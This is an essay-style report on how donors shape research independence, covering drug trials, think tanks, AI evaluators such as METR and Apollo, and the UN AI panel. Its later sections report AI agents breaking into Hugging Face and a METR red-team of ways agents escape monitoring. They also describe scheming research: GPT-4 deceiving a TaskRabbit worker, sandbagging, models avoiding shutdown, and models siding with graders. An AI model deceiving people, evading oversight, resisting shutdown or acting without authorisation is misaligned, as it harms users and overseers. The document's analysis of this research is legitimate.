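A donor who instead bribed three of the six opponents to change sides would raise the share to 70%. An official who read only that year's reports could hardly tell the two cases apart. Comparing each institute's reports from before and after the grant would help, since the bribed institutes would have reversed their positions. But CSET began with a donor's money, so it has no earlier reports to compare. The comparison also misses any researcher who decided not to write a paper that would be awkward for the donor.

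Selection does not require bad motives. Most donors support people they think are right, and the four institutes may well be right. But an official may mistake the 67% for a measure of what experts think.

### Honest researchers and a dangerous drug

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that selection did great harm in heart medicine. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had suggested that such drugs might prevent heart attacks but warned that they could also kill. His group wanted to test them by counting deaths, which would take years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

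Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. With that money they published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. Morganroth had held the same views before any company paid him. In 1989 a large trial reported that the drugs sharply increased deaths. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

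Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies had not asked him to change a result, but they cancelled his contracts. Selection can encourage self-censorship in this way, because any colleague who noticed could see that a similar finding might lose them contracts too.

Holman and Bruner also simulated the process. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. They use slightly different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better. Newcomers tend to copy the most productive researchers. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour its product. Everyone learns rationally from the data and ignores who paid for it. The group settled on the better treatment less often when the company provided money,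 and less often still when it provided more.

In the simulation, adding an independent funder made matters worse if it backed the most productive researchers, because the company had helped to make them productive. The new funder helped only if it ignored company-funded trials when judging applicants. The simulation shows that this could happen but is little evidence of how often it does. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the usual advice to find more donors. A second foundation that gives to whichever institutes publish most may just amplify the first foundation's choices.

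### Drug trials and policy reports

Medicine also has the best measurements of how sponsorship relates to results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies found this, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

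The sponsored studies were about as good as independent ones at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). Ordinary quality checks would therefore miss much of the problem. According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues say a sponsor can affect the outcome through the framing of the question and the design of the study. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival. But companies may also pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, so some of the difference may not be bias.

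The 1.27 figure can't be applied to think tanks. A drug trial has an outcome that reviewers can score as favourable or not, and few policy reports have one. A drug company also earns money from a favourable result, while a foundation that pays for research on pandemics usually has nothing to sell, though it may be attached to a theory. A closer parallel would be an AI company that funds research on whether governments should regulate AI.

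The medical evidence suggests that competent work can favour a sponsor through the choice of question, and that authors can conclude more than their results support. Policy research is probably more exposed to both problems, because most of it lacks a fixed plan, a control group or independent review. A similar ratio would also be hard to calculate for AI risk, because there are few institutes without large donors to compare against.

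### Evidence on think tanks and other nonprofits

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from American regulation, where federal agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with donations by the charitable foundations of large companies. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after receiving a donation from that company's foundation. The paper compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself at other times, so a lasting shared interest cannot explain the increase.

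The nonprofit's comments also became more similar to the company's in content. When a recent recipient of the company's money had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was more similar to the company's comment.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may sell their opinions, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them on a rule just as it comes up. The researchers doubt that companies could time their gifts so precisely, but cannot rule it out. Even if the second explanation is right, an official who doesn't know about the donation will mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support. Many of these nonprofits were charities or campaign groups, so the 76% is not an estimate for think tanks.

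*No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examines the donors of 45 leading foreign-policy and defence think tanks, including RAND. It reports that effectively all of them took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons, or from governments whose security depends on such weapons. Its percentages for each kind of donor imply that 42 of the 45 did. The definition of these governments is broad and includes every NATO member, so a grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry counts.

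Their interviews are more revealing. They spoke to nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors. Nearly all the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. Direct censorship was rarer, but one analyst's project had ended under pressure from its main funder, and another's think tank had closed after a government withdrew its money. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future funding. The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors helped. One thought it gave researchers more freedom, while another said researchers had to water down their arguments until no donor could object.

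Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that the money most strongly affects which people and questions get funded at all. This is plausible, but 13 interviews, some arranged through earlier interviewees, cannot show how common each problem is. They also had no good comparison group, because nearly every think tank takes such money.

*Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found that 21 of 27 think tanks with identifiable donors had received money from the defence sector, and that the media relied disproportionately on think tanks with such funding. Freeman reports a correlation and does not claim that the money caused the think tanks' opinions. His publisher, the Quincy Institute, is itself a think tank that argues for a less military foreign policy, and its donors presumably share that view.

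Gonzalez Hernando and Williams offer a theory, but no data of their own, about why donors may find it easier to change an institute's subject than its argument. Most think tanks had no experts on financial markets before 2008, but the crisis brought the subject public attention and new money. Funders who want publicity can also push researchers towards social media and other popular formats. But an established institute that dropped its usual arguments to please a donor would damage its reputation for independence and the trust that makes its advice worth paying for.

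That protection is weaker for a new institute with little reputation to lose, and it can fail older ones too. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams cite the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that came to look moderate as more strident rivals appeared. This hurt its chances with conservative donors, and the institute changed its political position.

Reputation and money can reinforce each other. An institute known for rigour can win academic grants, which make it look more rigorous, while one known for free-market views will find it easier to approach companies. Steady core funding only partly solves the problem of public standing, because outsiders may assume that an institute with a permanent patron speaks for that patron.

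### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 two existential-risk researchers accused their own field of discouraging criticism. They were Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three ideas: that people should explore ways of becoming something more than human, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They argue that few people hold all three, yet the field's best-known definitions of existential risk depend on them. Under Nick Bostrom's original definition, for instance, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress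 would count as an existential catastrophe.

They do not claim that this makes the approach false, but they worry that a small, unrepresentative group could build its values into risk estimates that affect everyone, and that people could use fear of extinction to justify dangerous emergency measures. They recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what it should become, adopting methods from established risk research, and giving the public more say over policy. They also list the field's main donors and suggest that the approach appeals to key funders, which would be a case of selection.

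Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She wrote that some readers engaged with it generously, but others tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told her and Kemp privately that people could lose their funding for criticising central figures in effective altruism. She said they did not know whether these fears were justified.

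Several funders replied that they were not. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A grantmaker called Nick promised that such a paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in his grant decisions. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the organisation, and that discouraging such work could do harm.

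Other commenters thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. One, posting as Rubi, complained that it covered too much and ignored obvious replies. For example, the paper questions the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but Rubi thought it had not dealt with the case for that policy. Cremer replied that the field's most influential texts did not have to meet such a high standard, and that the paper was meant to list open questions.

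Rubi also argued, stressing that the point was general, that funders may properly stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. Another commenter replied that it is hard to separate judging an argument's quality from disagreeing with its conclusion. The dispute is hard to settle because both are right. A foundation has to reject poor work, but its staff will tend to judge work poor when it challenges their beliefs.

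The episode is fairly good evidence that some researchers fear retaliation from funders, but weak evidence that it happens. Cremer did not identify a grant that anyone had lost over the paper, and a version of it appeared in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). But self-censorship depends on what researchers expect funders to do, and a public promise may not reassure someone whose next contract depends on a private decision. One commenter in the discussion stayed anonymous for fear of losing any chance of a job or grant in the movement. Nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write, but an anonymous survey could measure how common the fear is.

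### Who chooses the winners?

More recent critics have focused on how funders make decisions. The former Center for AI Policy employee who partly blamed funders for its closure also looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview. None seemed to have worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. By the critic's count, people with a research background outnumbered political advocates on these teams by about four to one. Such teams might favour research because they understand it best, without anyone intending to steer the field.

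The critic wants funders to publish written criteria and score applications against them, as American homelessness programmes do. Grantmakers could still overrule the scores if they explained why. The five funders received a draft of the criticism, and several people sent corrections, but the critic thought none affected the main point. The critic had run an organisation that these funders declined to rescue, which is a reason for some caution.

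Open Philanthropy has long defended "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for a few very large successes. On this view, a points system would favour safe projects with easily measured results and could have excluded AI safety in 2015, when few other donors took it seriously. Some defenders of the funders make a similar objection to letting the public or the wider movement vote on grants. These are good reasons to let grantmakers use their judgement, but not reasons to leave that judgement unrecorded. The critic concedes that success in AI policy is hard to measure, which makes it hard to choose sensible criteria but also makes it hard for funders to learn from their mistakes.

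The same problem is more acute with the shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity, because some of the money may go to groups that scrutinise Anthropic. In early 2026 another critic within effective altruism warned that groups calling for binding limits on AI companies would probably receive less of this money, even if every donor were sincere. The critic acknowledged that the staff disagree with one another and that some may fund Anthropic's opponents.

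This critic proposed checking three predictions within five years. The first is that wealth from Anthropic will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, which should be fairly easy to check. The second is that groups that recommend binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. The third is that the budget of METR, which evaluates AI models, will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry. The last two would be harder to interpret, because slower growth could also mean that donors honestly judged a group's work to be worse.

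## Can disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules secure independence?

Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules can make it harder for a donor to suppress a report or secretly fund one. They do much less to limit a donor's influence over which questions researchers study and which institutes grow. Six safeguards are common, and most institutes combine several.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
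|---|---|---|
| Publishing donors and amounts | A hidden interest, or heavy dependence on one donor | Whether the money changed anything |
| Refusing certain donors | Direct payment by a company under study | Free services, and money from the company's investors |
| Recusal | A researcher who owns shares in the company | A tie that the whole institute shares |
| Outside review | Weak evidence and overstated conclusions | Studies that nobody carried out |
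| A funder's promise not to see drafts | Requests for changes before publication | Authors who guess what the funder wants |
| A contractual right to publish | An attempt to suppress a finished report | A decision not to fund the next one |

Suppose a donor who owns shares in an AI company pays an institute to study whether governments should require such companies to test their models. If the institute names the donor, a journalist can look up the donor's shareholdings. If it also publishes the amount, she can tell whether the donor paid for one report or for half the payroll.

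The institute could instead refuse the money, which would remove the tie that disclosure only reveals, but somebody has to decide which donors to refuse. A ban on gifts from AI companies still allows gifts from their investors, and if the ban covered investors too, the field would probably lose some of its largest donors.

Recusal works when only some of the staff have a conflict of interest. A researcher whose husband works at a company can leave a project about that company to a colleague. But when one donor supplies most of the budget, every salary depends on that donor, and the staff cannot all step aside.

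A funder can promise not to see drafts, and a contract can give the institute the right to publish findings the funder dislikes, but neither safeguard obliges the funder to fund the institute again. Neither would have helped Robert Winkle, because the drug companies that cancelled his contracts had never asked him to change a result.

### What a transparency rating measures

The British news site openDemocracy grades think tanks and campaign groups from A to E on how open they are about their funding. In the list in *Who Funds You?* (Linares, 2022), more than 20 organisations have an A, while RUSI, the defence think tank, has a C. Those with an A include the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which analyses tax and public spending and backs no party, and the Fabian Society, which is affiliated to the Labour Party. An A means only that readers can find out who funds an organisation, so both organisations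 can have one.

Transparify, a similar project that has rated think tanks in many countries, scored each one on what it published online about its funding. Think tanks earned five stars for listing every donor with the amounts and the projects they paid for, four for sorting donors into several narrow bands by size of gift, and three for using a few broad bands. They earned two stars for a list of names with little or no financial information, one for an incomplete list, and none if they published no current information. On that scale, the AI evaluator METR would get two stars at most, because its website names many donors but gives no amounts.

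A top score does not establish that an institute's donor list is complete, because raters cannot inspect its bank account, and it does not show where a foundation on the list got its money. It also does not guarantee good past conduct. Labour Together has an A, although the Electoral Commission fined it in 2021 for declaring donations late. An E does not prove that donors dictate anything, because some people give anonymously just to protect their privacy.

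Ratings also go out of date. None of the openDemocracy grades is more recent than March 2024, and most are based on checks made in September 2023. An institute could have replaced its main donor since then.

### Does disclosure raise or lower trust?

The best-known experiments on disclosure come from medicine and psychology. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American physicians to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and source of funding. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had funded it.

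The physicians marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones. Some suspicion was reasonable, because sponsored trials often favour the sponsor, but good methods should have reassured them more. If officials react the same way, an institute that names an unpopular donor will lose trust however careful its work is, which gives it a reason not to disclose the donor.

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than people who were not told about the conflict.

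Both experiments suggest that readers are bad at working out how much to adjust for a conflict of interest. The results may not fully apply to think tanks, because policy research is very different from estimating coins in a jar, and a think tank that exaggerates will have to deal with the same officials again next year. Disclosure is probably more useful to journalists, rival researchers and auditors, who have time to compare an institute's findings with its donors' interests.

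### Nonprofits that assess AI companies

Independence is hard to secure for outside assessors of AI companies because the companies own most of the evidence. An assessor needs access to a company's models, records and staff, but must also be willing to embarrass the company.

Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, staff list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment, and what those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust" in the result. A researcher who once shared an office with someone at OpenAI would probably pass, while one who still held OpenAI shares would not. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

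The test can cover ties that nobody thought to ban. But METR's staff decide what the outsider would think, and they may be too used to the field's connections to notice which ones would surprise an outsider. As quoted, the test also covers only individual staff, not the organisation's donors.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and had signed an agreement not to disparage it. A list of METR's donors would not have revealed this. Barnes later wrote that the agreement probably had some effect on her, mostly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI companies would trust her with secrets. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. OpenAI eventually emailed her to say it would release her from the non-disparagement clause.

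METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a significant amount of free use of their models, which other customers pay for. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview's. Pooled funds combine many people's gifts, so outsiders cannot easily check whether any of the money came from an AI company's staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted, for information including its funding and its relationships with AI companies.

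Apollo Research, another evaluator, by contrast generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and any other grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company. Accounting firms work in much the same way. Charging fees means Apollo doesn't have to rely wholly on donors, but a company that dislikes its findings can hire another evaluator next time.

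### The right to publish, with redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

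OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These are real protections, and stronger than those of RAND's Air Force researchers, whose sponsor controls what the public may read. But assessors have less power than bank examiners, who work for a government that can compel a bank to open its books. An AI company agreed to these terms voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew them, so an assessor that hopes to be let back in may find it hard to refuse a request for a delay.

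Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report on a company's defences could help an attacker. One way to limit abuse of redaction is to let the assessor see the full text and tell readers whether the cuts matter. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would deliberately undermine people's work, and Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). But METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a company that tried to game the review.

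The agreed scope of a review may matter more than the redactions, because even an assessor free to publish all its findings cannot report on records it never saw. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in METR, whose review covered a specific set of questions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that METR explicitly said the review was not a full investigation of the causes.

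### Shared donors, investors and staff

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher sceptical of claims that AI threatens human extinction, argues that none of this makes the assessors independent. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that issued an open letter on how assessors should work inside AI companies. In the letter, the group asks companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

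Bak-Coleman traced the connections between the members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for the evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of Guidelight, one of the organisations he examines, had advised OpenAI, held a fellowship at CSET and run a programme at Longview. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there are exceptions and that his map is incomplete.

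He argues that a reasonable outsider who saw the whole map would trust the assessments less, so the evaluators fail METR's own test, though he does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He asks how people would feel if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for those companies' inspectors. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but he thinks this misses the point because public trust depends on the structure as well as on intentions.

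The assessors' best reply is their published work. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several ways for an AI agent to escape the company's monitoring. It also reported that when the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a central part of training. A captured assessor would probably not have published these findings. The assessors can also argue that few people understand these systems well enough to test them, and that most who do learned at an AI company or with the help of the same few donors.

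The oil comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an oil-funded inspector would be expected to play down the danger, while many of these donors pay for warnings about the industry in which they or their friends have invested. Critics reply that such warnings may still serve a company's interests. Crozier (2026) reported in the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). If alarm helps Anthropic against its rivals, such an organisation shows little independence by publishing a harsh report on OpenAI, and would show more by publishing one on Anthropic.

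Bak-Coleman is right about perception, and the evaluators chose a test that depends on it. But he has not shown that any assessment was wrong. His argument is strongest against relying on these organisations as the only check on AI companies, because twelve groups with similar donors and training could all overlook the same problem.

Preventing the industry from choosing its inspectors may matter more than finding money with no connection to the industry. The forum's proposal resembles the system of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The government regulator employs those inspectors and recovers most of its costs from compulsory fees on the industry, so a plant cannot hire a more lenient inspector or stop paying a strict one.

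### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise what researchers know about AI's opportunities and risks. It has 40 members, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. On 21 September 2026 it released its first short brief, on the OpenAI incident.

Four days later the British newspaper *Byline Times* reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026).

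Such a concession would not mean that anyone had broken the rules, because the rules are designed for experts who have conflicts and require them to disclose them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so once appointed. It does not require the UN to publish the declarations and has no rule on when a member must step aside.

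A draft circulated by the United Nations (2025) during the negotiations encouraged, but did not require, disclosure of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. A member could therefore leave out a shared donor because she believed it did not affect her judgement, although it might well trouble a reasonable outsider.

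The panel's donors are public, as the resolution requires. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came originally from technology. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's July report did not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include declarations of members' interests. They called this a failure of transparency but said it was not evidence of capture.

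Members can also have ties through their other work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI. When LawZero launched in 2025, its donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Readers of a panel report on AI companies would reasonably want to know about these ties, although the ties do not show that Bengio favours Anthropic.

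The United Nations' *FAQ* says that panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and that this helps to keep their advice impartial. It also says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This answers the July critics' question about whether governments would filter the reports as they do the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line.

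The documents support the critics' concerns about the panel's staff. Tucker and colleagues wanted a firewall between the panel and the UN's digital technology office because that office has its own policy aims. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office. Yet the FAQ confirms that the office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies.

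Conflicts of interest can arise from ties to a state as well as from AI investors' money. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

The brief does not obviously favour OpenAI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) draws its immediate lesson from overlooked cybersecurity basics and also questions how companies train their agents. But *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief treats a company's negligence as a technical mystery and gives too little weight to legal liability. If this is right, the panel members' research interests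 may explain the brief's emphasis. Several prominent members study catastrophic risk, and declaring shareholdings would not reveal that kind of imbalance.

Other scientific bodies have stricter rules. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations, a conflict committee and recusal rules for the AI panel. Their own article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel. The outlet that published it discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors, though this evidently did not stop it from publishing the criticism.

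The panel could also exclude people who work for AI companies. Oweke counts four of the 40 members as having their main jobs at large American technology firms. The European Union (2025) says that members of its own scientific panel on AI should be independent of every provider of AI systems. But exclusion would deprive the panel of some of the people who best understand the newest models, because they work for the firms that build them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise of no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. Such a cap would keep their knowledge available, but outsiders could check compliance only if the UN published the members' declarations.

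## What makes academics take their work seriously?

Academics mostly trust work that independent specialists have checked, used or repeated. Institutes on emerging-technology risk often publish without such checks, and until recently most computer scientists paid them little attention. Some of their ideas have since entered mainstream research, usually after someone turned a broad warning into something others could test. Academics have been slower to accept predictions of catastrophe.

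### How researchers earn standing

Suppose a researcher reports that an AI model lied to users in 20 of 100 trials. Peer reviewers can ask how she distinguished lies from mistakes, and recommend rejecting the paper if she has no good answer. After publication, other researchers may cite it, which shows that they found it useful or at least worth disputing. Another team may replicate it by running the same trials and getting a similar result. A university choosing a professor will look at all of this, and if she gets a good post, other academics will read her next paper more attentively.

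Research on emerging risks has trouble at each stage, including publication, which can be slow for work on AI even when a journal is quick by normal standards. For example, *AI and Ethics* received *AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), a review of the assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, in August 2025, accepted it in November and published it in January 2026.

No single discipline covers these questions, either. A virology journal or a computer science conference may have nobody who can judge both the virology and the AI claims in a paper. Even the boundaries of AI safety are unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that defining it as research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI doesn't fit how the field's researchers talk. People who work between disciplines also tend to publish less, which counts against them when departments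 hire.

Testing is harder still, because researchers can't replicate a human extinction. They can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI models ever deceive their users, but they must use judgement to infer a catastrophe from those parts, and reviewers can reasonably differ.

### A community that judges its own work

Much of the field's research therefore reaches readers through its own forums, funders and training programmes. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this system in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed presented the work in progress at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she explains that the team began by looking at the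 FTX Future Fund to find out who worked on AI safety.

The team analysed four of the community's activities: building an online community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. They mainly argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. To extend their example, forecasts that dangerous AI is near make her career feel urgent, she writes an essay for prize money, and the essay helps to persuade the next student. If the forecasts were wrong, few of the people involved would have much reason to look for the mistake.

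Ahmed says the community also has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, whose surveys reach the press and policymakers. Others have long used such institutions in the same way, so she does not call this a distortion of them.

The study describes one community closely but does not compare it in depth with any other. Economists also share textbooks, conferences and a job market, so the fact that a community is self-reinforcing is not evidence that its conclusions are wrong. But outside checks are more valuable in such a community, and AI safety has had fewer of them than economics.

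The people the study described rarely argued with it directly. When somebody posted its abstract and introduction on one of the field's forums, two readers complained about the writing and neither discussed its claims. Other critics found the study useful, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* took up its account of a culture that drives much current research and policymaking. Cremer and Kemp had already complained from inside the field about pressure against criticism.

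Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related case with more sympathy for the researchers. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from within the network it describes. The article says that AI safety researchers and their funders often live, work and socialise in the same few buildings. This helps them share results quickly, but they can also mistake agreement among friends for evidence, and their research concentrates on a few favoured topics.

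One such topic is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. A good reviewer would have pointed them to the older work. Some academics took up the topic anyway, and Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the reasons in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A topic can evidently become popular in universities partly because it attracts funding, so popularity is weak evidence of quality.

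David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy, rather than argue against peer review.

### Ape language and AI scheming

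In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought people would soon be able to talk to apes. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he studied the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, begging for an orange. Funders withdrew from the whole field after Terrace published his results.

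Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same mistakes in research on AI scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not want. All twelve authors worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, and they say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously. They make four complaints, though they add that not every study deserves all of them:

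- Anecdotes: GPT-4, an OpenAI model, famously deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.
- Missing comparisons: in a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may only show that models follow instructions.
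- Unclear theory: a model with orders both to finish a task and to shut down sometimes avoids shutting down. A model with conflicting orders about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.
- Loaded language: papers describe models as "pretending" or as "willing" to do harm, which implies human motives that the experiments have not established.

Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies had passed peer review. But ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the sandbagging paper, so they seem to have missed at least one.

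A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed most of this. The researcher agreed that measuring how often models misbehave requires careful comparisons, but argued that such comparisons matter less in a search for failures. If a company says that its model always follows the rules, one counterexample refutes the claim. The researcher firmly rejected the complaint about language, saying that a model can play a character with beliefs and desires, and that users mostly deal with that character.

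That is a good defence of the studies as evidence that something can happen, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how likely it is. Press reports that mentioned science-fiction films made this distinction easy to miss.

Later work has partly supported the early warnings. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, its 2024 study found that several models could scheme "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, in controlled tests by OpenAI and Apollo, several leading models behaved in ways consistent with scheming. The two organisations' July 2026 study made a clearer comparison, between versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

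OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, which showed that harmful and unauthorised behaviour now happens outside invented scenarios. But neither the experiment nor the incident settles whether models have lasting secret aims of their own.

### The case for forums and preprints

Speed is the main argument for publishing on forums or as preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal or conference has accepted them. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

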